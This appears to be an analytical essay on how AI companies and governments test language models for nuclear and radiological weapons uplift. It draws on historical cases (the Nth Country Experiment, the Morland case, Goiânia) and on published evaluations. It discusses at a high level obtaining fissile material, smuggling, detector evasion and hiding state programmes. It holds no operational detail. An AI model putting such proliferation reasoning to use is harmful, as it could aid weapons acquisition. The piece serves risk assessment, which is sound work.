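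The dates make it doubtful that the federal order caused these changes. The third version of the policy took effect on February 24, three days before Trump's announcement. Anthropic had also said in the Opus 4.6 card that it concentrated on biological risks because they had the largest consequences, and left nuclear assessment to its partners. It may have stopped setting a public threshold for nuclear risk because it did not measure that risk itself.

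Nuclear risk remains in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. That law took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When Anthropic released the framework, it said the document covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats and set out a tiered system for evaluating models against them. According to the Opus 5 card, the company now also uses the framework for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

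Anthropic's legal framework is therefore broader than its voluntary policy, at least as the company described it at the time. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement who would carry out a nuclear assessment. The obvious candidate was the NNSA, but if the agency has withdrawn, Anthropic would need another partner or a test its own staff could lawfully score.

### The NNSA and other developers

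Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the classifier. It promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. It is hard to tell whether any have done so. The forum has a group working on nuclear threats, but Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publishing on how AI might help create such threats can be hazardous. In a separate research update, the forum acknowledged uncertainty about which safeguards developers should build, and attributed this partly to heavy regulation and the sensitivity of nuclear information. The update focused on a different danger, that AI could make it easier to plan attacks on nuclear facilities.

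The NNSA does not appear to have announced comparable risk tests of any other company's models. OpenAI has come closest. In early 2025 it agreed to work with the national laboratories and said it expected the partnership to lead to "broader safety collaborations" on nuclear and other weapons risks, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership*. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to review proposed uses and advise on AI safety.

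By August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer connected to a classified network. The NNSA (2025) described the purpose as speeding up national security research, which is different from testing the models' dangers. But the arrangement removes one obstacle to such testing, because cleared staff can already question the models freely there. Any such tests might also stay secret.

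In its published nuclear tests of the o1 model, OpenAI instead used question sets that were unclassified, though potentially sensitive. It also recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects to question a version of the model that it had not trained to refuse.

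## The case that open expertise is enough

OpenAI's approach makes sense only if people who work from the open literature can judge much of what matters. Supporters of this view can accept that real weapon designs are secret and still argue that someone marking a model's answers seldom needs one. To tell whether a model gives real help, the marker has to recognise a sound approach, notice a serious mistake and know what a determined reader could already find in a library. A capable physicist can learn to do this from published work, and other physicists can then check the marking.

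The best evidence that open expertise is enough comes from two episodes, though both also show what outsiders lacked. In the 1960s, three physicists with no weapons training designed a nuclear weapon from public sources, and in 1979 a journalist published a roughly correct account of the hydrogen bomb.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon without using any secrets. The laboratory wanted to know whether "a few well trained people" could produce a credible design "with a modest effort", according to the operating rules reproduced in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967). Analysts used "Nth country" to mean whichever state got the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified US records, traces the phrase to France's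 first test in 1960, after which analysts' concern shifted from a fourth nuclear power to an indefinite number of them.

David Dobson had just finished a doctorate in atomic physics, and David Pipkorn had just finished one in solid-state physics. Both worked on the project half-time. Robert Selden, an Army officer who had studied liquid helium, joined them full-time in March 1965. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden had taken only one semester of it. Selden recalled mentioning all the nuclear physics he could remember at his job interview, and finding it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little he knew.

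The three could read anything unclassified and ask for help with computing, but they had to avoid all classified information. They also had to assume that any material could be made into any shape. The experiment therefore tested only design, not the work of obtaining the material or building the weapon. The laboratory gave them Q clearances anyway, because under the born-secret rule anything they invented would be Restricted Data.

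Senior staff at Livermore stood in for the colleagues who would have run experiments for a real country's designers. The physicists described in writing the experiment or calculation they wanted, and the staff wrote back with a result, using only information and techniques from the open literature. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that the laboratory required written exchanges to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The staff also volunteered nothing. Frank compared them to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that the road goes to Boston without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

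The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, and the laboratory tested it by calculation the following April. The three had spent about three person-years on the project, almost half of which Dobson and colleagues attributed to writing the final report and other documents. The physicists had picked the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was more interesting, and thought they could have finished the easier one much sooner.

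The design was good. Frank, a veteran weapon designer who edited the laboratory's reports on the experiment, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

If three beginners could produce a workable design from the literature of the 1960s, an experienced nuclear engineer with today's much larger literature should be able to recognise one. The three also had some idea of the limits of their knowledge. They wrote that their design was "credible without a test" but that they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon (hydrogen bomb) without testing it.

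### What the weapons scientists supplied

Only people with access to secrets could confirm that the experiment had succeeded. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, analysed the design with the laboratory's computer codes, which the three designers could not use. Their results disagreed with some of the designers' figures, and they concluded that confidence in the expected yield was "unwarranted". Open sources had been enough to produce a design that would work, but not to predict its yield reliably.

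Without that check, an observer would have known only that three clever people believed their design would work. They might have been just as confident in a design with a fatal flaw, and one success is not enough to estimate how often confident outsiders are right.

The designers' own history of the project is more troubling for a marker who relies on open literature. In autumn 1965 they thought they were a month or two from finishing. They then began some calculations that led to what they called "a completely new level of understanding", which they had not known was possible. They wrote that they would have submitted a cruder design if they had known how long this would take. A marker who stopped studying before doing such calculations would also have felt ready to grade other people's answers.

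When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not. Livermore hired selectively, and he placed all three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. A developer that relies on open expertise has to find people of similar ability and persuade them to spend months on a subject in which they may not be allowed to publish.

The three worked inside a weapons laboratory, so they kept a record of anything they might have learned by accident, and Frank included it in the report. The record mentions an odd paperweight on a colleague's desk, seminar notices that a secretary rushed to collect, and a remark about thermonuclear weapons that Dobson cut short by walking away. Dobson observed that none of the conversations would have counted as a possible leak if the speaker had known nothing about weapons. The Department of Energy's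 no-comment policy rests on the same reasoning, that such remarks are informative only because the speaker knows the secrets.

The laboratory treated two facts about the experiment as unclassified: the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. Almost everything else was secret. The department released part of the summary report in 1995 after a request from the National Security Archive, but its reviewers withheld the list of published works that the physicists had used and all discussion of those works.

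This is a serious practical difficulty for open expertise. Anyone can read the publications, but the government keeps secret which ones proved useful. To grade answers well, a marker has to work that out again, and the resulting notes could themselves be Restricted Data.

### Howard Morland and the hydrogen bomb

Morland, a journalist who campaigned against nuclear weapons, had much less training than the Livermore three. In 1978 he wanted a model of a hydrogen bomb to illustrate his lectures, and Morland (2005) described how he worked out what should go inside it. He asked a physics seminar in Alabama whether anybody knew the secret, read two encyclopaedias whose drawings did not match, and interviewed five eminent people, "none of whom was both helpful and knew the secret". *The Progressive* gave him $500 for travel, which paid for guided tours of six of the seven factories that made the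 components.

Morland also showed people his drawings and noted what they said. George Rathjens of MIT, who had for years challenged his graduate students to work out the secret without any of them succeeding, told him that an early version would not work. The breakthrough came in Los Alamos, when a veteran of the wartime bomb project commented on one of the encyclopaedia drawings. Morland never saw a classified document, but he used brief comments from people who knew more than he did, as well as published sources, to decide which of his guesses to keep.

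The magazine later sent the drawings to Rathjens, who forwarded them to Washington, and the government sued. Its lawyers accepted that some of the information in the article was public but argued that nobody had published its core before. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at wartime Los Alamos, swore that the public literature did not contain the article's design concepts. He did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew them.

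Other witnesses disagreed. In one affidavit in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a witness calls the article an "extremely important disclosure" to a country that wanted a hydrogen bomb. Another witness saw nothing in it that a reader could not work out from well-known physical principles. The judge, Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him but decided that it would only add to the opinions on each side.

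Bethe knew the secrets, but his evidence did not end the argument, because the witnesses disagreed about how much the article added to what was already public. That depends on what is in print and how hard it would be for a competent stranger to put it together, which can't be judged just from knowing the correct design.

Warren thought putting the article together was an achievement in itself. An author needed enough expertise to separate relevant from irrelevant information, and had to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. He cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized country move faster and "by-pass blind alleys", though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide ("One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement"). In modern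 terms, he thought a well-chosen combination of public facts could provide uplift.

Language models are good at this kind of combination. A grader using only open literature can check each fact in a model's answer. It is harder to judge whether combining those facts would save a weapons programme a year, and the affidavits suggest that even distinguished physicists would disagree.

### How the lawsuit helped Morland

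The government's position weakened over the summer of 1979. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a Livermore weapon-test report on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library and mailed copies to newspapers. Government lawyers replied that a reader would need Morland's article to understand the report, and the injunction stayed in place. Then a student newspaper printed an account of the bomb by another independent researcher, Chuck Hansen, and the government declared the case moot. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks the government did so to avoid losing. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

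By then the lawsuit had made Morland's drawing of a hydrogen bomb more credible than any rival. Several people had published such drawings, and readers had no way to choose between them until the government went to court over Morland's. Wellerstein writes in *News and Notes* (2015), a post on his blog Restricted Data, that Morland's became the "standard" depiction, "apparently validated by the government's interest in the case".

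The court papers revealed more, because the lawyers and the Energy Department's classification specialist had to name the disputed ideas to argue over whether the article contained secrets. Morland read censored copies of these papers after the case ended and used them to correct his design. He also had help from a magazine article, the report from the library shelf and an anonymous envelope sent from the Naval Research Laboratory. Some of the explanations the government had tried to suppress were wrong, and *The Progressive* printed a full page of corrections a month after the article.

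*The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a Physics Today review of Wellerstein's book, asks whether the government itself leaked the secret by trying to suppress Morland's drawings. Morland says it did, at least in part. Officials who respond to a chatbot's answers risk leaking secrets in the same way.

Morland and the Livermore physicists both did well on the main idea and less well on the details, and neither could tell from the open literature which of their details were wrong. A grader with their knowledge could probably tell answers that showed an understanding of the subject from plausible nonsense. The same grader would be much less reliable when an answer was right in outline but its correctness depended on one specific detail.

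### What nuclear secrecy has protected

Defenders of open expertise can also argue that the remaining secrets are worth less than their classification suggests. The US government published the physics behind one of its two wartime bombs within days of using it. In 1951 it let a witness describe the other in open court at the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were accused of spying for the Soviet Union. The hydrogen bomb's design stayed secret until Morland's article. According to Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace*, no other country developed one during the rest of the Cold War, except possibly Israel. He concludes that information had not been the obstacle. A country still needed materials, practical experience with simpler weapons and a large nuclear industry.

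Wellerstein made a broader claim in an interview with D'Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He said that access to information that can be written down usually doesn't explain why states that tried to build nuclear weapons succeeded or failed. In his view, politics, cost, treaties, allies and sabotage explain more. He allowed that secrecy might still slow a country down and give diplomacy more time. He didn't consider this argument crazy, but he thought it was hard to find evidence for it.

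That concession matters for AI testing because uplift includes help that saves time. If keeping a piece of information secret delays a weapon by a year, it is worth testing whether a model reveals it, even if secrecy never stops anyone from getting the bomb. Wellerstein's evidence is also mostly about states, which can hire physicists and let them learn from their mistakes. A small group has less time and fewer people, so it might gain more from a correct answer. Unlike a stolen document, a chatbot can explain its answers and respond to follow-up questions.

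One of Wellerstein's examples counts against the open-expertise case. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Wellerstein says the Soviets used the material to coordinate their research and "as something to check against", rather than as a blueprint. The Soviet programme had excellent physicists of its own, and they still found secret data useful for checking their work.

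Wellerstein thinks that people inside the secrecy system are bad at knowing what is already public. Few of them have practice in looking, and they can struggle to tell a real secret from something officially classified that is also on Wikipedia. A panel made up only of cleared experts might therefore credit a chatbot with revealing something that a student could find in an afternoon. A specialist who has spent a career with published sources can better judge what is already public, and can explain that judgement in public. Wellerstein never sought a clearance for his own research because he saw no value in knowing things he could not share.

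Open expertise is also strongest on the weapons most relevant to terrorism. Wellerstein notes that after the attacks of September 2001, officials worried less about compact modern warheads and more about the crude designs of the 1940s, which would be good enough for a terrorist group. Historians and physicists have discussed those designs in public for decades. Selden, who later worked in weapons development and became the Air Force's chief scientist, thought a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon if its members were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Those resources would have to include the nuclear material, which the rules of the experiment had let him assume he had.

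### What OpenAI measured without secret data

OpenAI has published results from tests of nuclear risk that used no classified information. In February 2025 it released deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports. For the accompanying system card, OpenAI tested the system on two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT.

The first set had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on subjects relevant to the spread of nuclear weapons. The second had 87 questions that required connections between fields, additional calculations, and expert or tacit knowledge (practical know-how that specialists rarely write down). OpenAI said the second set covered nine topics but listed ten. Eight concern radioactive sources, sabotage or getting past detectors. Only two, enrichment and improvised nuclear devices, are mainly about nuclear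 weapons, where secrecy matters most.

Deep research scored about 3 percentage points higher than the earlier o1 model on the first set, a difference of about seven questions. All the models except the older GPT-4o did about equally well. On the second set, deep research scored highest, at 74 percent.

OpenAI concluded that the system "cannot meaningfully assist" in developing radiological or nuclear weapons, but added that this assessment was "limited by what we can test". It could not fully assess certain steps in weapons development without classified information, and it wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy. It also pointed out that nuclear material and the facilities to produce it are expensive, tightly controlled and hard to hide.

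OpenAI had also asked nine specialists to question o1 in conversation. It found them through a senior member of its national security team, screened them for experience in industry and government, and trained them on its risk thresholds before they began. Unlike a fixed list of questions, a conversation lets a specialist follow up on a vague reply and find out whether the model understands what it has written. But a former weapons designer cannot tell OpenAI that an answer contradicts classified information, only that it contradicts published sources such as textbooks.

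### What multiple-choice questions can show

Hecla could choose questions whose answers he could establish from open sources, so his answer key could be accurate without any secret data. This is a good reply to the claim that an uncleared marker cannot know which answers are right. Secrecy still limits what such a test can cover. It cannot directly measure how well a model handles problems whose solutions are classified, because nobody could write those questions from open sources.

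The test may give indirect evidence of how a model would do on unpublished problems. A model that fails at published reactor physics is unlikely to solve an unpublished weapons problem, so a very low score would be reassuring about both. A high score is harder to interpret, since the model might or might not be able to go beyond the published work. Deep research's score of 74 percent is not low, so OpenAI's conclusion that it could not meaningfully help has to rest mainly on OpenAI's judgement about the remaining obstacles.

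The number is also less precise than it looks. With 87 questions, chance alone puts the 95 percent confidence interval at roughly 63 to 82 percent. Guessing inflates the score as well. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4

A score of 74 percent then implies that *k* is about 65 percent. OpenAI did not state how many options each question had, so four is an assumption. More options would bring *k* closer to 74 percent.

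A model's score on separate questions also does not show how likely a user is to complete a project with its help. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model has a 74 percent chance of being right on each, independently of the others. It would get all ten right about 5 percent of the time. But the same score could mean very different amounts of uplift for different users. A careful user could do much better than 5 percent by noticing errors and asking again, and someone who already knew nine of the steps would need help with only one.

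OpenAI's nuclear results lack a human score, which would be the most useful addition. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer its biology questions on faulty laboratory procedures. Their median score was 42 percent, against 28 percent for deep research, so readers could see that the system was still behind. A score of 74 percent on the nuclear questions is alarming if practising nuclear engineers would average 50 percent, but much less so if they would average 95. OpenAI could find out by paying engineers to take the test, and nobody would need a security clearance.

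Hecla's questions were not available online, which mattered because deep research can search the web. On college-level hacking challenges, many of which had published solutions, the system succeeded in 56.8 percent of attempts. The figure fell to 39 percent once OpenAI excluded attempts in which the system had found hints or answers. Unpublished questions avoid that problem, but they also prevent other specialists from inspecting the answer key. An open-literature test is easier to check than a classified one only if the developer lets somebody check it. OpenAI could show the questions to outside reviewers in confidence, whereas the NNSA can share Restricted Data only with reviewers who are cleared.

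Academic researchers have published tests of hazardous knowledge that anyone can inspect. One that OpenAI used, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI describes it as covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and does not mention nuclear weapons despite the benchmark's name. Officials might classify a public nuclear version as a compilation, even if each question were unclassified on its own.

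### Nuclear risk in OpenAI's current policies

The deep research results are now too old to be strong evidence about current models. In that system card, OpenAI rated deep research's cybersecurity risk as medium. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 2026 the company's Astra model had reached its critical threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Progress in cybersecurity does not prove equal progress in nuclear knowledge, but it would be a mistake to assume that models' nuclear knowledge has not improved.

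OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, gives nuclear risk a fairly low priority. Even in the deep research card, the company rated cybersecurity risk and biological and chemical risk but not nuclear risk. It said it focused on chemical and biological threats because they had the lowest barriers to entry. When it later revised the policy, it listed "Nuclear and Radiological" as a research category. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines research categories as areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The company said it was working on threat models and more advanced tests for these categories.

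That classification still appears to apply. OpenAI's September post on Astra links to the same page as the current policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) lists biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the tracked categories. OpenAI may still test nuclear knowledge outside those categories.

As at Anthropic, the document OpenAI wrote for regulators is broader than its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under California's law and the European code of practice. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together as one of the main categories that OpenAI assesses and mitigates. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI has therefore told regulators that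 it manages nuclear risk, while the Preparedness Framework treats nuclear risk as a subject on which OpenAI is still developing tests.

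## The case that material matters more than weapons data

OpenAI doubted that deep research could help much with a nuclear weapon, partly because the material is hard to get. Someone with a perfect design might still have nothing to build it from. If this reasoning is taken further, the dispute over who grades the answers becomes secondary, because many questions about getting material don't involve secret weapon designs.

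### The fissile material barrier

Nuclear weapons need fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, in the form of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope a weapon needs, and raising that share takes an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it from highly radioactive waste.

Plants that produce nuclear material for weapons are large or give off detectable emissions, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) points out that a small laboratory can be enough for the final assembly of a weapon. Governments and inspectors have therefore long watched the production of material, both as the main constraint on new nuclear states and as the main warning sign. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy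 Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, aims for about a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a significant amount of material.

A state with enough money and time can build the plants, but it must obtain equipment that other countries restrict, and either avoid discovery or withstand the consequences. Inspectors can miss a secret programme, as they largely did with Iraq's extensive one until 1991.

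A small group has no realistic way to produce fissile material, so it would have to steal or buy some. The known black market offers very little. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material have involved grams, and the last one involving kilograms was in 1994. Some sellers offer material that is not radioactive. But seizures record only failed deals, and nobody knows how many sales have succeeded.

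### Why design help could still matter

Help with weapon design can matter even when material is scarce. Suppose a group has a chance *m* of getting enough material and, if it does, a chance *d* of turning it into a working weapon. Its overall chance is *m* × *d*. If *m* is 1 in 1,000 and *d* is 20 percent (both numbers are invented), the overall chance is 1 in 5,000. A model that raised *d* to 80 percent would make it 1 in 1,250. That risk is still small, but it is four times as large as before, the same increase as if the model had quadrupled *m*.

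The argument from material therefore needs another premise. One possibility is that *d* is already high, because a competent group could work out a crude design from published sources. The Livermore experiment and the bomb that Princeton student John Aristotle Phillips designed on paper give this some support, although nobody built either design. Zhang and Henderson quote Phillips describing himself as a "below-average" physics student.

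Another possible reason is that AI could help more with obtaining material than with design. This is far from obvious, because a chatbot can explain physics but cannot supply plutonium.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an actor's route to causing harm as a ladder. Each actor starts with some of the rungs, AI adds others, and some are still missing. On this approach, testers should ask how a model's help changes the whole route, which a score on one kind of task cannot show.

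### A nuclear test without weapon design

Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights have run a test of nuclear weapons risk that left out weapon design. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the task. Volunteers played a black-market smuggler with $75,000 and had to plan how to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon and take it across an international border. The researchers set no minimum education for this task because introductory nuclear physics teaches little about weapon design and no standard course covers smuggling.

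Unlike most tests of AI for nuclear risk, this one had a comparison group. Volunteers spent six hours planning with either a search engine or an unreleased AI model. Some of the search engine group returned for another four hours to improve their plans with the model. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The technical markers had advanced training in the field, weapons expertise or decades of experience at reactors. The operational markers had studied terrorism or organised crime, or had worked in the military, intelligence or the police. The listed requirements for both groups did not include a security clearance.

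Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10 percent of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch with the model and in plans revised with it. The nuclear plans did not meet this standard, even though the experts rated the model's teaching at least as good as a specialist's in 26 percent of the nuclear cases. Good explanations apparently did little to help people whose problem was finding and moving the material.

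The researchers also asked how likely the plans were to work. For plans made with the model, the technical markers put the average chance of delivering the material at 8 percent, and the operational markers at 14 percent. Both figures were below the study's 17 percent threshold, which came from 23 known thefts or transfers of high-threat nuclear material. Authorities had recovered the material in 19 of those cases.

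That threshold is uncertain. With only 4 apparent successes in 23 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 39 percent, and the count leaves out undiscovered thefts. The comparison between the groups is better evidence, but it covers only one model. The exercise also ended when the material reached its destination, so a model that was excellent at weapon design could have passed.

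### Radiological devices and the Goiânia accident

The same study did find uplift for radiological weapons, in a scenario where the attacker was a lone person with $7,500. The markers put the average chance that a plan made with the model would expose people to radiation at 23 percent, above the 7 percent threshold drawn from 42 past plots. The developers then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the 23 percent reflects experts' opinions of written plans and only 3 of the 42 plots had led to any use of radioactive material. The result still shows that a test can find a worrying increase in ability without using secret weapon designs.

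Hardly any of the knowledge needed to spread radioactive contamination is Restricted Data, and an accident in Goiânia, Brazil, shows how little knowledge is needed. Around the end of 1985, a private clinic moved to new premises and left behind a cancer-treatment machine containing radioactive caesium, without telling the licensing authority. In September 1987, two people removed the part containing the caesium, thinking it might have scrap value, and broke it open at home. A junkyard owner bought the remains and noticed that the material glowed blue. Friends and relatives came to look at it, and several families received fragments.

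Four people died, according to the IAEA's *Radiation sources*. The authorities screened about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated, or one in 450. Workers demolished seven houses and removed 3,500 cubic metres of waste. The agency attributed the volume to very strict clean-up limits, which officials had set under political and public pressure. Much of the cost of a radiological attack could likewise come from the response to it.

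Nobody in this chain of events knew what the material was, let alone anything about weapons. A deliberate attack still wouldn't necessarily be easy, because an attacker would have to find a strong source and handle it without being incapacitated.

### Lost and stolen sources

Radioactive sources go missing regularly. The IAEA's latest figures, published in March 2026, list 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that 730 of these were thefts or attempted thefts. Most of the lost or stolen items were sources used in industry, medicine or materials analysis.

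Few of the incidents seem to have involved anyone who wanted to cause harm. Physics Today reports that 359 of them, nearly 8 percent, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. The intent was unclear in 24 percent. The IAEA (2025) considered only three of the 147 incidents in 2024 likely to involve trafficking or malicious use.

These totals depend on what governments choose to report. In one recent year, only 32 of the 145 participating states reported any incidents, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The figures therefore support the modest conclusion that radioactive sources are much easier to obtain than fissile material and that people have rarely tried to use them as weapons. A model that made planning easier might make such attempts more common.

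Some information about radiological threats is still secret, but it mainly concerns security. It would help a thief or smuggler to know a particular site's weaknesses, its guards' movements or the smallest amount of material that a border detector can pick up. The executive order on ordinary secrets allows officials to classify both programmes for safeguarding nuclear materials and the vulnerabilities of protective systems. Even the database of thefts behind the 17 percent threshold is not public. To mark a model's advice on evading a detector, a tester might need someone who knows the detector's limits, which a weapon designer with full access to Restricted Data might not know.

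### Khlaaf's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, doubts that a chatbot could develop dangerous nuclear abilities by itself, which is the assumption behind the whole debate. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) describe AI's contribution to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "hypothetical". They call it an "unproven hypothesis" that models gain unforeseen abilities as developers train them with more computing power, and argue that the models' neural networks cannot solve problems outside their training data. They also argue that attention to such weapons has distracted policymakers from the military use of AI for surveillance and targeting, which already endangers civilians.

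If they are right, the data a company gives its model is what matters. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data could absorb "potential nuclear capabilities", which attackers might extract. It also argues that AI companies lack the expertise to recognise and protect nuclear secrets. Its examples include OpenAI's partnership with the national laboratories and the use of AI to prepare licence applications for reactors. On this view, closer cooperation between AI companies and nuclear agencies could create the danger the agencies hope to prevent.

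The warning about training data is sound, but it applies only weakly to the known tests of Claude, because the NNSA did not share the detailed answers with Anthropic. A company that trained a model on weapons laboratories' files would run a much greater risk.

The claim about what models can't do is harder to defend. The Livermore physicists had no secret data either. Allison and Herzog cite research in which AI models produced new mathematical proofs and chemical reaction mechanisms, and models have become much stronger since they wrote in 2025. It is no longer safe to assume that a model can only repeat what it has read. This does not show that a model could get weapon physics right without experiments, which are much harder to do than checking a proof.

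A model can also be dangerous without discovering anything. The radiological result in the Amazon study came from people with little training who got better at using mostly public knowledge. Khlaaf and her co-authors wrote before that study, which is the most direct evidence against treating all such risks as hypothetical, although its nuclear result fits their doubts.

Experts who met in February 2026 were more cautious than Khlaaf. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises their discussion, which included more than 60 people from government, industry and research. They considered the dangers of nuclear weapons comparatively well understood and those of AI "uncertain, dynamic, and more broadly distributed". They also thought that a wider range of people could misuse AI than could misuse fissile material, even with safeguards. Most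 of the discussion concerned AI in nuclear command systems, so it has little bearing on uplift. But the participants also said that AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations and that policymakers often don't understand what current models can do, and this problem affects uplift tests too.

### Help for state programmes

AI could still play a large role if the focus is on material, because producing material is a technical problem. Allison and Herzog think that language models could advise a state on designing enrichment plants, modelling reactors and reprocessing fuel. Combined with 3D printing, the models might help the state make parts that export controls would stop it from buying. They could also help the state hide its work. Allison and Herzog acknowledge the argument that states often struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes, but reply that general-purpose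 AI is so widespread that many states will already have people who can use it.

To explore what this might mean, they model a race between technologies that help a state build weapons in secret and technologies that help others detect it. The first kind starts at 20 on an abstract scale and grows along an S-shaped curve:

*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5*e*^(−*gt*))

Here *t* is the time in years and *g* sets the speed of progress. The ceiling of 120 represents physical limits, since obtaining material would take time even with a superintelligent adviser. Detection starts at 50 and rises in two steps, to 55 after three years and 59 after seven.

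The model assumes one secret attempt every 20 years on average. Almost every attempt fails while detection is well ahead of concealment, but 90 percent succeed once concealment is well ahead. Each year that concealment leads therefore adds roughly 0.045 (0.05 × 0.9) to the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade. The table gives the model's results for three speeds of AI progress, with the crossover dates calculated from its equations.

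| AI progress | Concealment overtakes detection | Undetected attempts expected in ten years | With large, early investment in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | after 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive | after 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | after 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 |

If states also try more often because their chances are better, the expected number of undetected programmes in the fastest case rises to 1.44, which gives a 76 percent chance of at least one.

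Allison and Herzog present the model as a way of organising the problem, not as a forecast. The starting values are judgements, and the ceiling of 120 is twice the highest level detection reaches without the extra investment, so concealment is bound to overtake detection eventually. The model cannot show that AI will help states hide the production of material, but it does show why that possibility matters. The world relies on detecting this production, so help with concealment could do more damage than help with weapon design.

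Tests that focus on material can still involve classified information, because Restricted Data also covers the production of weapons material. Although testers can avoid most nuclear secrets when they study a smuggler or someone planning to spread radioactive material, they can't when they ask whether a model could solve a hard problem in an enrichment plant.

### What a weapon-design test would miss

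A test built only around weapon design would miss help with:

- stealing or buying existing material, and smuggling it
- obtaining equipment despite export controls
- building and running enrichment or reprocessing plants
- hiding a programme from inspectors, satellites and intelligence agencies
- everything to do with radiological devices

It might also miss practical engineering, such as finding out why a part keeps failing, if the questions dealt only with theory.

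OpenAI's question sets cover some of these subjects, including enrichment and getting past detectors, and the Amazon study covers smuggling and radiological attacks. Neither measures how much a model could help a government run a secret programme over several years. Amateurs working for a day cannot stand in for a state's engineers, who would bring the model a long series of specific problems and try its suggestions on real equipment. A realistic test would need to compare experienced engineers working with the model and without it, and people who have run enrichment plants would be among the best qualified to judge their work.

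## Which judgements need Restricted Data

An engineer who has run an enrichment plant may know little about weapon design, and a weapon designer may know little about smuggling. No single expert can mark a whole uplift test. The claim that only cleared experts can judge these tests therefore needs to be checked separately for each kind of task.

### What outsiders can check

A marker can check whether an answer is accurate by looking it up in the open literature, calculating it, or comparing it with secret data. The table shows how much each method can check in six broad categories of task.

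| Task | Open literature | Calculation | Secret data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic physics | Settles almost everything | Settles much of the rest | Needed for materials under weapon conditions |
| Material production | Covers general theory and most reprocessing | Gives rough quantities | Needed for critical steps and components, especially in enrichment |
| Weapon design | Covers the main ideas | Tests rough plausibility | Needed to tell whether a specific design would perform as predicted |
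| Simulation | Covers standard methods | Can confirm that a program solves its equations correctly | Needed to tell whether the results match real weapons |
| Procurement and planning | Covers rules, prices and past cases | Checks costs and timetables | No weapon data needed, but sometimes a site's security details |
| Radiological devices | Covers almost everything | Estimates doses and contamination | No weapon data needed, but sometimes a site's security details |

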